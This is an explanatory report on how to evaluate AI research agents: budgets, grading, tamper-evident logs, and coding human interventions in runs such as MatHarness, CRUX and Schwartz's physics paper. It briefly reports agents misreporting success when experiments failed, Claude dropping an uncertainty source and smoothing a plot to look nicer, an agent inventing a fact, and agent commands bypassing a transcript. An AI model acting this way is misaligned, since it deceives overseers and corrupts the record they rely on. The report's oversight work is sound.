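Kapoor and colleagues argue that an agent's knowledge that it is being tested mainly threatens tests of alignment, since an agent that completes the task in a capability test has shown that it can. This is right about publishing the app, but the number of requests for help depends on what the agent chooses to do, and the instruction directly changes that choice.

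An agent told nothing about requests may see no downside to asking and hand every difficult decision back to the operator. A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent what it may ask for freely and that inventing a fact is worse than asking for it, and to let whoever reads the log count the requests. This wording is based on a single incident, but an operator could test it by running the same task with and without the penalty for asking.

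### Time and money

Without a fixed budget, an operator can keep trying until something works and then present the success as typical. First Proof's second batch had a time limit but no spending limit. The bills for the four systems ranged from $117 to $4,799, so readers can at least see what each score cost.

In the shadow evaluations, the original authors helped set budgets they considered sufficient for the question. Both OpenClaw agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and were encouraged to use what remained. More money would probably not have helped them. GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money testing hypotheses before scaling one up, which partly explains why its experiments were too small. Managing a budget is part of research, so running out early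 counts against the agent. An evaluator who cares only about the agent's ideas could top up the budget, but would have to report it.

A spending cap can also end a run for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Building and submitting the iPhone app cost about $25, and checking whether Apple had approved it cost about $975. The team had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of the usual 30, which raised the cost considerably. With a $500 cap, the agent might have run out of money while waiting for approval, and it would have looked unable to publish an app.

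### Who grades the result

Developers who grade their own agents can be too generous, as OpenAI's change of mind about Problem 2 suggests. The usual alternatives also have problems. An automatic grader needs a fixed measure of success, which open-ended research lacks. Anonymous peer review is erratic. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that a rerun would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that gets in. AI reviewers can be too lenient. For example, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts from the shadow evaluations, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

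The papers' original authors were much harsher. Nguyen, who gave the alarm paper its 1 out of 6, objected most to its claim that no such signal could work, which it based on a few failed signals. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who gave the persona paper its 2, found the choice of traits, measures and data hard to justify, but rated the paper's originality 3 out of 4. He also singled out the finding that a model could adopt a style associated with misbehavior without misbehaving.

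These graders knew the question better than most reviewers would, but they were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that he would have left out of a real review. That is a different fault from failing to answer the question in the prompt. The graders were also co-authors of the evaluation, and some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this, and they published the reviews, whose main criticisms are specific enough for other experts to check. For example, whether Nguyen's objection is correct depends on the agent's argument, regardless of who wrote the paper.

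The team also asked twelve collaborators for predictions before showing them any results, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that the outcome was obvious. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent would earn at least a weak accept. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely failures expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, but the agents got past every technical obstacle except the OpenClaw bug.

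First Proof kept its graders further from the systems. Thirty mathematicians graded solutions labeled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so they did not know which system had written which. At least two of them read each solution. They could give a proof with a gap the grade of "minor revisions" only if they would trust a specialist to repair it without checking the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof received at least that grade however bad its citations were, so solutions with serious attribution problems still passed. Anthropic and OpenAI helped pay for the experiment, but Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the money came without conditions.

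| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (no answer to one problem) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The first two columns of grades count as passes. Hiding the systems' names protects the ranking from favoritism, but it doesn't remove every bias, because the referees still knew they were grading AI work and at least one was evidently judging solutions to his own problem.

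The shadow evaluations date from the summer of 2026 and consist of only five runs, including the pilots. They are good evidence of how Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol handled those questions, but weaker evidence about agents in general. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They planned follow-ups on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Stronger models have come out since, so the two rejections don't establish a limit on what agents can do now.

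## Recording the run

Rules about when people may step in are of little use if nobody can check afterwards whether people followed them, as in First Proof's first batch. A transcript records a run's messages, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results in order. A log adds the configuration, files, costs, timestamps and grading. Working out who did what usually requires the full log.

### What a log has to contain

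In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues divide the record into inputs (everything the agent has before it acts), execution (the loop of steps it goes through) and outputs (what it hands in and how graders judge it). Several components produce these items:

| Part | What to record | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task, constraints and starting files | Benchmark (in open-ended research, the operator) |
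| Inputs | Tools, standing instructions and stopping rules | Scaffold |
| Inputs | Any system prompt the company adds | Model provider |
| Execution | Replies, reasoning text and requests to use tools | Model |
| Execution | Tool results, error messages and changes to files | Scaffold and the environment it works in |
| Outputs | Final submission and the reason the run ended | Model and scaffold |
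| Outputs | What the grader saw, the grading rules and the decision | Benchmark (in open-ended research, the reviewers) |

This scheme is for benchmarks, where the task's author finishes writing it before the agent starts. In open-ended research, the operator sets the task and may keep contributing until the end. A research log therefore also needs the exact text, time and sender of every human message, and any file that a person touched.

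How much of the log a reader needs depends on the question. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the execution part may be enough to find skilled steps, but judging whether an agent cheated also requires the full instructions. Assigning credit requires at least both. If the log of the owl run began with the agent's first reply, a reader might think the agent chose to test on left-out sites, when its standing instructions required that test. Kirgis and colleagues name missing context of this kind as the most common obstacle to log analysis.

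### Records written by the scaffold and by the agent

A scaffold can automatically record each step of a run before anyone knows how the run will end. Many agents also keep their own record. Trehan and Chopra had Claude Code, the agent that ran their experiments, write a log at the end of each session. They told it to record the work completed, the decisions made and the reasons for them, and the exact names of files created or changed. It had to add a new entry each time without changing earlier ones, and leave out plans for next steps.

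This instruction is sensible for its main purpose, helping the agent remember its work between sessions. The resulting record is weaker as evidence of who did what, because the agent being examined writes it and decides which of its actions count as decisions and what the reasons were. It can get this wrong without being dishonest. In Trehan and Chopra's runs, agents lost track of earlier decisions as sessions grew longer, and often announced success when an experiment had clearly failed. The evaluation step then repeated the mistake because it relied on report files from the execution stage instead of the raw logs.

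The instruction also has no heading for human input. If the owl agent had followed it, the entry might have read "restricted both counts to shared hours, because the volunteers come at dusk," which is true but leaves out the ecologist's question about hours.

An agent's own notes are still useful as an index to a long log, and they may include a reason that appears nowhere else. A reader can look up each note in the scaffold's record and check what came just before it.

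The developers whose agent is under test often produce the scaffold records too, and the logging software can fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) for its evaluation software lists a fix from 28 October 2026 that stops agents' commands from bypassing the transcript. It is safest to store the log where neither the agent nor the operator can change it, and to note which version of the logging software produced it.

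### Current formats and tools

Inspect is UK AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations. According to AISI's *Log Files*, it writes a log for every task, recording the model, settings, score for each problem, amount of text processed and any errors. A command can turn the log back into a configuration file for repeating the run.

Inspect also keeps a timestamped list of events, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* describes several types that can help distinguish the agent's work from human intervention. When a person reviews an agent's tool call and changes it, the approval event can record both the original and the changed call. An input event records what someone typed on the screen, and another type can show that an operator stopped the run.

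By default, Inspect saves the exact request and response only for the first few calls to each model and any that fail. For other calls, it keeps the messages in its own format. It also cuts long text to 100 lines in its record of commands run in the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent runs code. If the agent found the answer on line 101 of a file, that record won't include it. An evaluator can recover most of the missing text by saving every exact request, since the requests contain whatever text reached the model.

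OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software, is more cautious about recording content. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies what to record about a single call to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds records for creating an agent and setting it to work. The conventions have separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which would reveal a silent switch. The text of messages and instructions is optional, so a log can follow the conventions and include the time and duration of every call but none of the words. This suits a company looking for slow or failing calls, but anyone who wants to assign credit has to turn on text recording before the run. The conventions have moved, according to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*, so details may have changed.

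Research workbenches attach a record of the run to each result. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app in which every figure comes with its code, its software environment, a plain-language description and the full message history. According to the app's documentation, the record also includes a log of every command that ran and a reviewer agent's findings. The code attached to a figure is a tidy script for reproducing it and can differ from what ran, so Anthropic advises, "If the Code tab and the log disagree, trust the log."

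When a user edits a text file in the app, it saves a new version and keeps the old one. But it deletes temporary files a few hours after a session ends unless the user asks to keep them, and deleting a project permanently removes its sessions and results. The results are also stored on the user's computer, so the person whose contribution may be in question controls the evidence.

These tools are starting to work together. For example, Transluce provides software that loads Inspect logs into Docent, its analysis tool. Kirgis and colleagues want common formats so that others can repeat an analysis without first rebuilding the log.

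### Human help as an event

*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold for computational materials science with an unusually strict ban on editing files directly or guiding the agent off the record. People can only send the agent a message labelled as coming from a supervisor, or approve or reject a proposal at a decision point. The agent has instructions to treat such messages as authoritative and to acknowledge briefly what it changed in response. The scaffold stores each intervention alongside the plans, results, failures and claims, so a reader can trace a later conclusion back to the intervention.

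In the owl run, such an event would record the time, the ecologist's name, her exact question about hours, the river-noise explanation she was replying to, and the changes the agent then made. The log could also categorize the intervention, for example as a correction or a change of goal, but the exact words matter more because a reader can use them to challenge the category.

Fei and colleagues used MatHarness for several weeks to study how zinc moves within a copper–zinc catalyst. They report 13,679 tool calls and 16 human interventions: the initial assignment, three technical corrections, one constraint on method, two changes of goal, and nine approvals or choices between options.

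Readers can check the paper's account against this list of interventions. The paper presents a change of research goal as an example of MatHarness adapting to evidence. In this account, the system found that the effect depended on the shape of the crystal surface and made surface shape part of the question. The same change appears in the list as human steering. The paper also describes how MatHarness found that a damaged file was making a calculation restart repeatedly, and fixed the problem. That fix appears in the list among the human corrections, and an appendix mentions "a one-time human diagnosis."

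Both versions may be partly true, since an agent can propose a change and a person can then tell the agent to make it. The sequence and wording of the stored events would show who suggested the change first. A paper that reported only a total of 16 interventions would have hidden the conflict.

The rule against unrecorded help works only if people follow it. MatHarness ran on a shared computing cluster, and on such systems someone with the right permissions can usually change a file without telling the agent. An evaluator who relies on the rule should therefore also monitor the files.

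### What usually goes missing

A restart can split one run into several files. Retrying a failed evaluation in Inspect starts a new log under the same task number and reuses the problems the agent had already finished. One cleanup option then deletes the older logs of interrupted attempts. Someone who receives only the last file may think the run went smoothly. The same could happen with the session resets in the shadow evaluations if the log began after the last reset. Inspect can also rebuild the log of a crashed run, but UK AISI's *inspect log* lists an option that leaves out the events to save space. An evaluator who wants to assign credit should leave that option off.

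Long runs also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the scaffold shortens or summarizes the earlier part. The summary may keep "compare only the shared hours" but drop the fact that the ecologist suggested it, so the model's input no longer shows whose idea it was. A log therefore needs both the full history and the shortened text that the model received. Before a fix on 6 October 2026, Inspect could drop the task from the recorded conversation when it shortened an overlong run. MatHarness assembles fresh context for the agent from its stored files, so a reader would need to know which files it used at each step.

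If the scaffold saves only the main agent's conversation and not those of its subagents, a reader sees a subagent's conclusion but not the web page it came from. Inspect can group events and link each group to its parent group, so a reader can follow a subagent's work. However, it did not record an outside agent program's calls to tools on the evaluator's machine as separate events until late October 2026. A record of the main agent alone can also omit other models' contributions. Fei and colleagues list models from four companies, so a reader with only that record could credit an idea to the wrong model.

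The operator's other conversations are harder to record. The ecologist might ask a second chatbot why the counts differ, then type its answer to the agent. The log would show her message accurately, but the idea would look like hers. A suggestion a colleague made in person would be even harder to trace.

*Test Driving Claude Science* (2026) gives an innocent example. A researcher at the University of Virginia asked the app to analyze changes in species' conservation status. The question arose because a reviewer of an earlier paper had objected that a claim about such changes needed data. The prompt mentioned only the data source, a general topic and a preferred programming language, so even a perfect record of the session would leave out where the question came from. The record was still valuable for showing what happened after the prompt. In a quick look through the code, the researcher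 found choices they probably wouldn't have made.

Whole runs and earlier versions of the scaffold can also be missing from the record. Trehan and Chopra released their prompts and a selection of outputs, but they didn't record changes to their pipeline in a way that lets others compare versions. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell which changes led to their one success. A team can at least number each run before starting it, so that anyone who later counts the attempts can see whether one is missing.

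The model provider's bill is another check, because the provider charges for calls whether or not the operator keeps the transcript. Fei and colleagues could not fully use this check because they paid for some models by subscription and others by use, and kept no central record of how much text the models processed.

### A ten-line log with a gap

Suppose that the ecologist never asks her question about hours. She fixes the problem herself in compare.py, the agent's script for comparing the two counts, and tells nobody. The scaffold's log looks like this:

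| Line | Time | Event | Fingerprint of compare.py |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | Operator sends the prompt | no file yet |
| 2 | 14:09 | Agent writes compare.py | 3fa1 |
| 3 | 14:10 | Agent runs it: microphones find 62% fewer owls | 3fa1 |
| 4 | 14:16 | Agent blames river noise | 3fa1 |
| 5 | 14:18 | Operator asks, "are you sure about the counts?" | 3fa1 |
| 6 | 14:25 | Agent edits compare.py to remove owls counted twice | 8c07 |
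| 7 | 14:26 | Agent runs it: 55% fewer | 8c07 |
| 8 | 15:31 | Operator writes "continue" | e5d2 |
| 9 | 15:32 | Agent runs it: 9% fewer | e5d2 |
| 10 | 15:40 | Agent reports that the counts covered different hours | e5d2 |

The fingerprint is a short code that the scaffold computes from the file's contents, so it changes whenever the file does. The fingerprint column shows that the script changed between lines 7 and 8, while the agent was waiting for a reply, although no line records an edit. Without that column, the agent would seem to have solved the puzzle after a simple nudge.

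The scaffold also saved a copy of the script at each line. The copies from lines 7 and 8 differ by one instruction, which keeps only the owls counted while both the volunteers and the microphones were listening. That instruction contains the key idea. The agent's final report may honestly describe a script that the agent did not write in full.

The gap proves that the log is incomplete, but the ecologist may not have made the edit. A subagent could have made it, or a program that the agent had left running. The reader can check the subagents' records and the list of running programs, and ask the ecologist. It also helps if people and agents use separate accounts on the machine and the system records which account changes each file. The scaffold should fingerprint every file in the project, because if it monitored only the script, it would miss a change to the spreadsheet of counts.

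### Detecting changes to the record

Timestamps show the order of events and any long gaps, such as the 65 minutes between lines 7 and 8. But they come from a computer's clock, and someone who controls the computer can usually change them, so a second source of times helps. Since October 2026, Inspect has logged the IDs that model providers assign to requests, even when it doesn't save the exact calls. If the provider keeps matching records, an auditor can compare them with the log.

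Version control software such as Git stores snapshots of a project, called commits, and shows the differences between them. Digital Watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing* reports advice that an agent should commit after every meaningful unit of work and send a copy to a server. This helps with recovering from mistakes, but the commits are too far apart to show who did what. If the ecologist edits the script between two of the agent's commits, her edit will be recorded under the agent's name in its next commit. The scaffold should take a snapshot whenever control passes between the agent and a person.

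A hash chain protects the log itself. A hash function, written H below, turns any text into a fingerprint that is practically impossible to match with different text. The scaffold computes the fingerprint of each line from the line itself and the fingerprint before it:

h₁ = H(line 1), and hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, line n) for every later line.

If the ecologist later changes her message in line 5 from a question to "continue", every fingerprint from h₅ to h₁₀ changes. But if she has the only copy, she can recompute them and nobody will notice. The scaffold therefore has to send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the team during the run. Git links its commits in a similar way, so a Git history needs the same precaution.

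Some changes to a log are legitimate, since graders make mistakes that someone has to correct. When an evaluator corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the software keeps the old score and can record who changed it and why. But people can also save changes with Inspect's general function for writing logs, so this history shows only the edits made with the editing function. Logs can also change by accident. Until a fix on 25 October 2026, messages already in an Inspect log could change if the agent later edited them in memory. A hash chain detects this only if the scaffold computes each fingerprint as soon as it records the line.

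These methods can't reveal what nobody recorded. In the owl example, all ten fingerprints would be correct because the log never included the ecologist's edit. The edit was discovered only because a separate record of the files didn't match the log. Similarly, comparing the log with the provider's records can reveal missing model calls. But an evaluator normally can't access any record of a conversation on the ecologist's phone. The operator can at least sign a statement listing every run and all outside help. The statement could still be false, but it would commit the operator to a specific claim that a witness or a later document could disprove.

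### Confidential logs

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold logs, which may contain personal data, unpublished research or trade secrets. Logs may also contain the solution to a test problem, which could end up in the training data of future models if released. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators restricted access to the rest. They argue that companies should release logs on these terms by default when they announce a model.

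The value of a redacted log as evidence depends more on what the developer removed than on how much. Removing the exact nest locations would barely weaken the owl run as evidence, but removing the ecologist's messages would make it nearly useless. If the developer has blacked out an operator's message, readers can't rule out that it contained the main idea. A redacted log should keep the sender, time and position of every message and give a reason for each cut.

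The developer can give the full log to an independent reader under a confidentiality agreement. The reader then reports how many messages people sent and whether any contained ideas about the research. Outsiders have to trust the reader, but they don't have to rely on the developer alone.

The developer can also prove that the reader received the same log that existed when the run ended. The scaffold fingerprints each line and builds the chain from those fingerprints instead of the text. The developer publishes the chain's final fingerprint when the run ends. The developer can then replace secret lines with their fingerprints in the public version, and anyone can still check the whole chain.

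Anyone could guess that a short hidden line says "continue" and check the guess by comparing fingerprints. The scaffold should therefore add a long random string to each line before fingerprinting it, and the developer should disclose the strings for hidden lines only to people allowed to read those lines.

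## Classifying what the human operator contributed

Even with a complete log of the operator's messages, someone has to judge what each one contributed. Counting them can mislead badly. An operator who types "continue" forty times because a server keeps timing out has added nothing to the research. Someone who names the key idea in a single message may have done the hardest part.

Schwartz and Claude exchanged 51,248 messages over 270 sessions while working on his physics paper. At one point he wrote, "Your collinear sector is wrong," and told Claude to derive the faulty piece from first principles. The mistake was in the central formula, on which every later result depended. Claude had failed to find it, and Schwartz needed hours to be sure what was wrong.

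### Three questions about each message

To code a message, meaning to assign it to a category, ask what the agent had before the message arrived, what content the message added, and whether that content appears in the result. The ecologist's three messages from the original owl run would look like this:

| Message | What the agent had | Content added | Trace in the result | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
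| "continue" | A half-finished analysis, stopped by a usage limit | None | None | Nudge |
| "are you sure about the counts?" | Counts that included some owls twice | Where to look for a mistake | Corrected counts | Steering, though it looks like a nudge |
| Do the volunteers and microphones cover the same hours? | The times of all visits and recordings, which it had not compared | The main explanation | A new analysis in which most of the gap disappears | Steering |

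To find out what the agent already had, the coder must read its files and earlier drafts as well as its last reply. If the agent had already planned to compare the hours, the ecologist's question would only have led it to run that test sooner. Writing out the added content as a plain statement, such as "the two counts may cover different hours," also helps, because operators often phrase suggestions as questions. A long message may contain several such statements, and each needs its own code.

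An operator's suggestion may leave a trace in the output, such as a line in a script, a figure or a claim in the paper. The coder should also list suggestions that left no trace because the agent tried and dropped them, since they may have used up the agent's time or ruled something out. The coder should check the prompt, the attached files and the scaffold's standing instructions for suggestions in the same way. Otherwise an operator could make a run look more autonomous by moving a hint from a later message into the prompt.

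A trace shows that the agent used the operator's idea, but the agent might have had the same idea an hour later without help. A message that contains no ideas can also affect the outcome, for example if the operator writes "try again" only after wrong answers.

These judgments are partly subjective, so two people should code the messages independently and report how well they agree. At least one should know the field well enough to recognize when a technical question contains an idea. Both should record what the agent already had and what each message added before they look at the final result, because knowing how a run ended may lead them to read too much into an early message.

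The percentage of agreement looks too good when most messages are trivial. Suppose each coder reads the same 50 messages and labels 45 as nudges and five as steering. They agree on 42 nudges and two steering messages, which is 88% of the total. But two coders who handed out these labels at random in the same proportions would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

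κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, so by this measure the coders agree only weakly about which messages mattered. They should also publish the six messages they disagreed on, because the message that decided the outcome could be among them.

### What kind of help it was

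In MatHarness, Fei and colleagues sort human interventions into seven categories:

- initial specification: the research question, its scope, its constraints or the computing resources;
- domain clarification: scientific information or an interpretation that was missing;
- local correction: a fix to a simulation's setup, the software or an analysis;
- goal steering: a change to the research goal or its priorities;
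- method constraint: a rule that the agent should or should not use some method;
- auditor escalation: a ruling on an uncertainty or conflict that the system can't justify settling itself;
- termination decision: stopping or redirecting the project.

The categories make a log easier to search, but they overlap. The ecologist's question about hours could count as a domain clarification, because it draws on how volunteers work, or as a local correction, because it fixes the comparison.

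Counts of operator contributions also don't measure importance. The log of the zinc study contains only one method constraint, in which a person told the system that if an attached molecule seemed to change zinc's preference for the surface by more than 0.5 electronvolts, it should treat the result as an artifact of the surface rearranging itself. This rule removed eight of 25 results. The paper's main finding, that most of the molecules tested keep zinc away from copper surfaces, rests on 14 of the remaining 17. The rule may well be physically sound, but it determined which results were kept, and the paper's main text credits this filtering to "automated auditing."

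Nine more interventions are all classed as escalations and approvals, although they differ greatly in content. In one, a person chose which research proposal to pursue. In another, an auditing agent noticed that the draft compared two crystal surfaces carrying different amounts of the same molecule, and a person moved computing time to the new calculations this prompted. The fairer comparison overturned the draft's central claim. The agent supplied the key criticism, and the person mainly had to agree.

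Fei and colleagues also separate one-time technical fixes, which they turned into reusable skills, from the oversight that every run needs. They use only the recurring oversight to measure the agent's continuing autonomy. This makes sense for estimating how much help the next run will need, although they report only one run. Anyone assigning credit for that run should still count the fixes in full as human help.

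### Why the agent needed help

Kapoor and colleagues instead classify help by its cause. In CRUX, their project for testing agents on real-world tasks, they separate unavoidable help from help that reflects the agent's own limitations. Only one of the five interventions in the iPhone app run reflected the agent's limitations. It involved lost login details, and after asking for help, the agent found a stored access key and carried on. The other four were unavoidable. For example, Apple blocks automated clicks on its two-factor login prompts, and a person had to approve the app's release.

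Some of these labels were judgment calls. One of the four unavoidable interventions followed a crash of OpenClaw, and Kapoor and colleagues flag their decision to call this an infrastructure failure. That label is reasonable if the claim is about the model, but OpenClaw was the scaffold, so a customer who wants a working agent would count the crash as the agent's failure. They also describe the lost login details as a memory problem and not a gap in capability, but keeping track of such details is part of the capability a ten-day job requires. The invented phone number isn't among the five interventions, because nobody stepped in.

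The cause of an intervention and its content need separate codes. Suppose only a person may request confidential nest records for the owl study. The ecologist's help is then unavoidable, but if she forwards the records with a note that these owls go quiet after midnight, she has also steered the analysis. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the request for readable prose reflected the agents' limitations but added no scientific content.

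### When people make only "strategic" decisions

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks redesigning an image classifier. The classifier was a vision transformer, which normally compares parts of an image with one another. This one could compare only channels, the features it computes across the whole image. The agent ran about 100 experiments, changed one thing in each, and kept the change if accuracy improved.

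The two researchers list nine interventions. They call all of them strategic and state that the agent made every tactical decision, such as which hypothesis to test and what code to write. Four of the nine look like this when we ask what came before and after:

| What the researchers did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gave access to research papers, allowed changes to the code and required each idea to have a source | Only six of the last 29 experiments had helped | The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76% |
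| Moved to a harder dataset and advised re-tuning | The settings came from an easier dataset | Three settings turned out to have the opposite effect |
| Required bold ideas and listed five example directions | Every experiment extended the current best model | The agent's later experiments adapted all five directions |
| Ended the project | Six experiments in a row had failed | The best model so far became the result |

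The list of five directions had the most visible effect. One direction, low-rank attention, simplifies the comparison between channels. The best model of the final phase used it and raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, from 77.65% to 77.91%. The list also included sparse and linear attention, neither of which the agent had proposed on its own, even though it had read a brief that mentioned them.

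The claim about tactical decisions may still be literally true, because the researchers presented the list as examples, and the agent picked a published low-rank method, chose where in the network to put it and wrote the code. But the claim doesn't show that the agent set the direction of the research, and Safdar and Saadeldin openly label the list a direction-shaping intervention. The word "strategic" can understate this help, because the agent struggled both to choose a direction and to recognize a dead end. Late in the project, it repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of design, and then proposed another small variation.

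The list of interventions is also less complete than stated in its title. According to an appendix, oversight took one to two hours a day during active phases and included unblocking the agent. The appendix also describes a script, missing from the list, that stopped the agent from training models on the wrong machine.

The starting files may have contributed even more. The agent's first experiment added a processing layer and produced about 80% of the total improvement on the first dataset. The experiment record classifies this as a change to a setting, not to the code, so the model the researchers supplied probably already had an option for this layer, and the agent's contribution was deciding to turn it on.

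### Two supervised projects

The computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on a puzzle about a cube-shaped grid with m points along each edge. From each point, a traveler can take one step forward in any of three directions, and stepping off one side leads back to the opposite side. The task is to divide all these steps into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once, for every m above 2. Knuth reports in *Claude's Cycles* (2026) that his friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6.

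Knuth had already solved the case m = 3, and Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, so a general answer probably existed. Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact wording and told it to update a progress file after every test program. He restarted Claude when random errors stopped it, and had to remind it to update the file after every two or three programs. After about an hour, on its 31st exploration, Claude found a construction for odd m. Stappers tested it for every odd m from 3 to 101, and Knuth wrote the proof.

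The restarts and reminders contained no mathematics, so a coder would label them nudges. They may still have helped, because Claude found the construction after returning to a solution from ten explorations earlier and noticing a pattern in it, which is easier with good notes. Stappers's later help with even m was steering, because he suggested using CP-SAT, a solver from Google. Claude had been running slow searches, and with CP-SAT it found individual solutions within seconds, but not a general construction.

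Schwartz first asked for his entire physics paper in a single prompt, and every leading model failed. He then supervised Claude Opus 4.5 under rules that let him send it only text. He could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations from GPT or Gemini. The rules meant that all his help was in writing, but they didn't limit how much physics he could put in a message.

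The wrong formula was one of several problems Schwartz had to catch. Claude left one source of uncertainty out of a plot because it looked too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. Schwartz also took Claude through the standard checks, each of which took it about five minutes and exposed errors. Naming a check counts as steering here, because Claude could do the checks but had not identified which ones it needed.

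Stappers's messages contributed almost nothing to the content of the construction for odd m. Without Schwartz's messages, the physics paper would probably have been released with an error in its central formula. Newer models have overtaken both versions of Claude, so the two cases are more useful as examples of kinds of supervision than as evidence of how much supervision a current agent needs.

Schwartz's acknowledgments also show how a summary can misplace credit. In them, he credits himself with directing the project and validating the calculations, and Claude with performing "all calculations," including one for a core ingredient called the one-loop soft function. But he also writes that Claude's attempt at this calculation went wrong and that GPT eventually solved the integral. Classifying the messages would have revealed GPT's contribution, because its solution was content that Claude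 didn't have before.

### Using models to code the messages

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) used models to classify tens of thousands of messages, a task few people would do by hand. The messages came from three sessions at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. One scientist directed a team of Claude agents that mapped how tiny particles pack together in a film. A lead agent passed work to specialists, which ran the instrument, analyzed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results.

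For the audit, models first labeled each message by its main purpose, without seeing who sent it. They then extracted separate ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, since one message can contain several. They linked each idea to the decisions and code changes that followed, and a link counted only if at least two of three model verifiers accepted it.

The division of labor looks very different depending on what we count. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text and sent 58–72% of the messages whose main purpose was to offer an idea, but proposed only 20–21% of the separate ideas. In the third session, the lead agent sent 42 messages labeled as ideas but proposed 283 ideas. Someone could therefore make the scientist look in charge by quoting the share of idea messages, or the agents by quoting the share of ideas.

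Tracking what happened to each idea is more informative. Of the scientist's ideas, 48–61% led to a code change, compared with 36–45% of the lead agent's and 25–30% of the specialists'. When someone other than the proposer decided on an idea, the scientist made the decision 51–55% of the time.

Luthra and colleagues also record who introduced, noticed and fixed each error. In one case, the team had set the instrument's minimum step to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting without checking that it worked. The scientist noticed that the instrument was still measuring at points 0.05 mm apart, and a specialist agent fixed the code. Across the sessions, 59–68% of corrections involved more than one participant, so crediting a correction to the human or the AI alone would often be wrong.

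The audit depends heavily on models' judgment. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the messages using two differently worded prompts, which were treated as two raters. Their labels agreed closely (κ of at least 0.86), but this mostly measures how consistent one model is with itself. On a sample of 60 messages, Claude's labels for purpose agreed with those of two human raters at κ = 0.44 and 0.48, while the two humans agreed with each other at 0.47. Two OpenAI models agreed with Claude more closely, at 0.68–0.71. The sample deliberately included 17 hard cases, which lowers all of these figures. Still, models seem to interpret the same instructions more similarly than people do, so agreement between models can't replace a comparison with people.

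Luthra and colleagues report that 61–67% of messages involved interpretation or judgment, but this figure depends strongly on how much interpretation a message needs to get the label. In a sample of ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, Claude applied the label to 90%, while the two people applied it to 65% and 49%. The models followed the instructions and applied it to any message with some interpretation in it, while the people tended to require that interpretation make up most of the message.

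The finding that about half of all decisions drew on another participant's input is more robust. When the team counted only the cases that both OpenAI models confirmed, the estimate fell from 42–52% to 37–46%. The data come from one scientist at one instrument, so the percentages may not apply to other teams. A sensible approach for a similar audit would be to have models find the messages that might contain ideas and two people code them.

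### Who decides what in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives an idea of what to expect when nobody has classified the messages. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

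If research sessions are similar, someone who says that Claude "did the work" may be right about the execution but wrong about the plan. But most of the sessions studied involved software, and a typical one had only about four exchanges. The attributions also come from a model reading the transcript, and the averages weight trivial and crucial decisions equally.

Anthropic also had a model rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. In typical novice sessions, each prompt led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output. In expert sessions, it led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. A long stretch of uninterrupted work can therefore mean that the agent needed little help, or that an expert gave most of the help in the prompt.

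## Re-running with the scaffold or the human help changed

The owl log shows that the agent used the ecologist's question about hours, but not whether it would have compared the hours without her. To find out, someone has to re-run the agent several times while she stays silent, because an agent rarely does the same thing twice. Researchers call this an ablation, a re-run with one component removed or replaced to see how much it mattered. The component can be a human message, part of the scaffold or the model itself.

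### Two models and two scaffolds

Suppose that a team tries a weaker and a stronger model, each with a plain scaffold and with one tailored to the kind of task. These invented figures are the success rates on a set of problems:

| | Plain scaffold | Tailored scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 5% | 15% |
| Stronger model | 30% | 60% |

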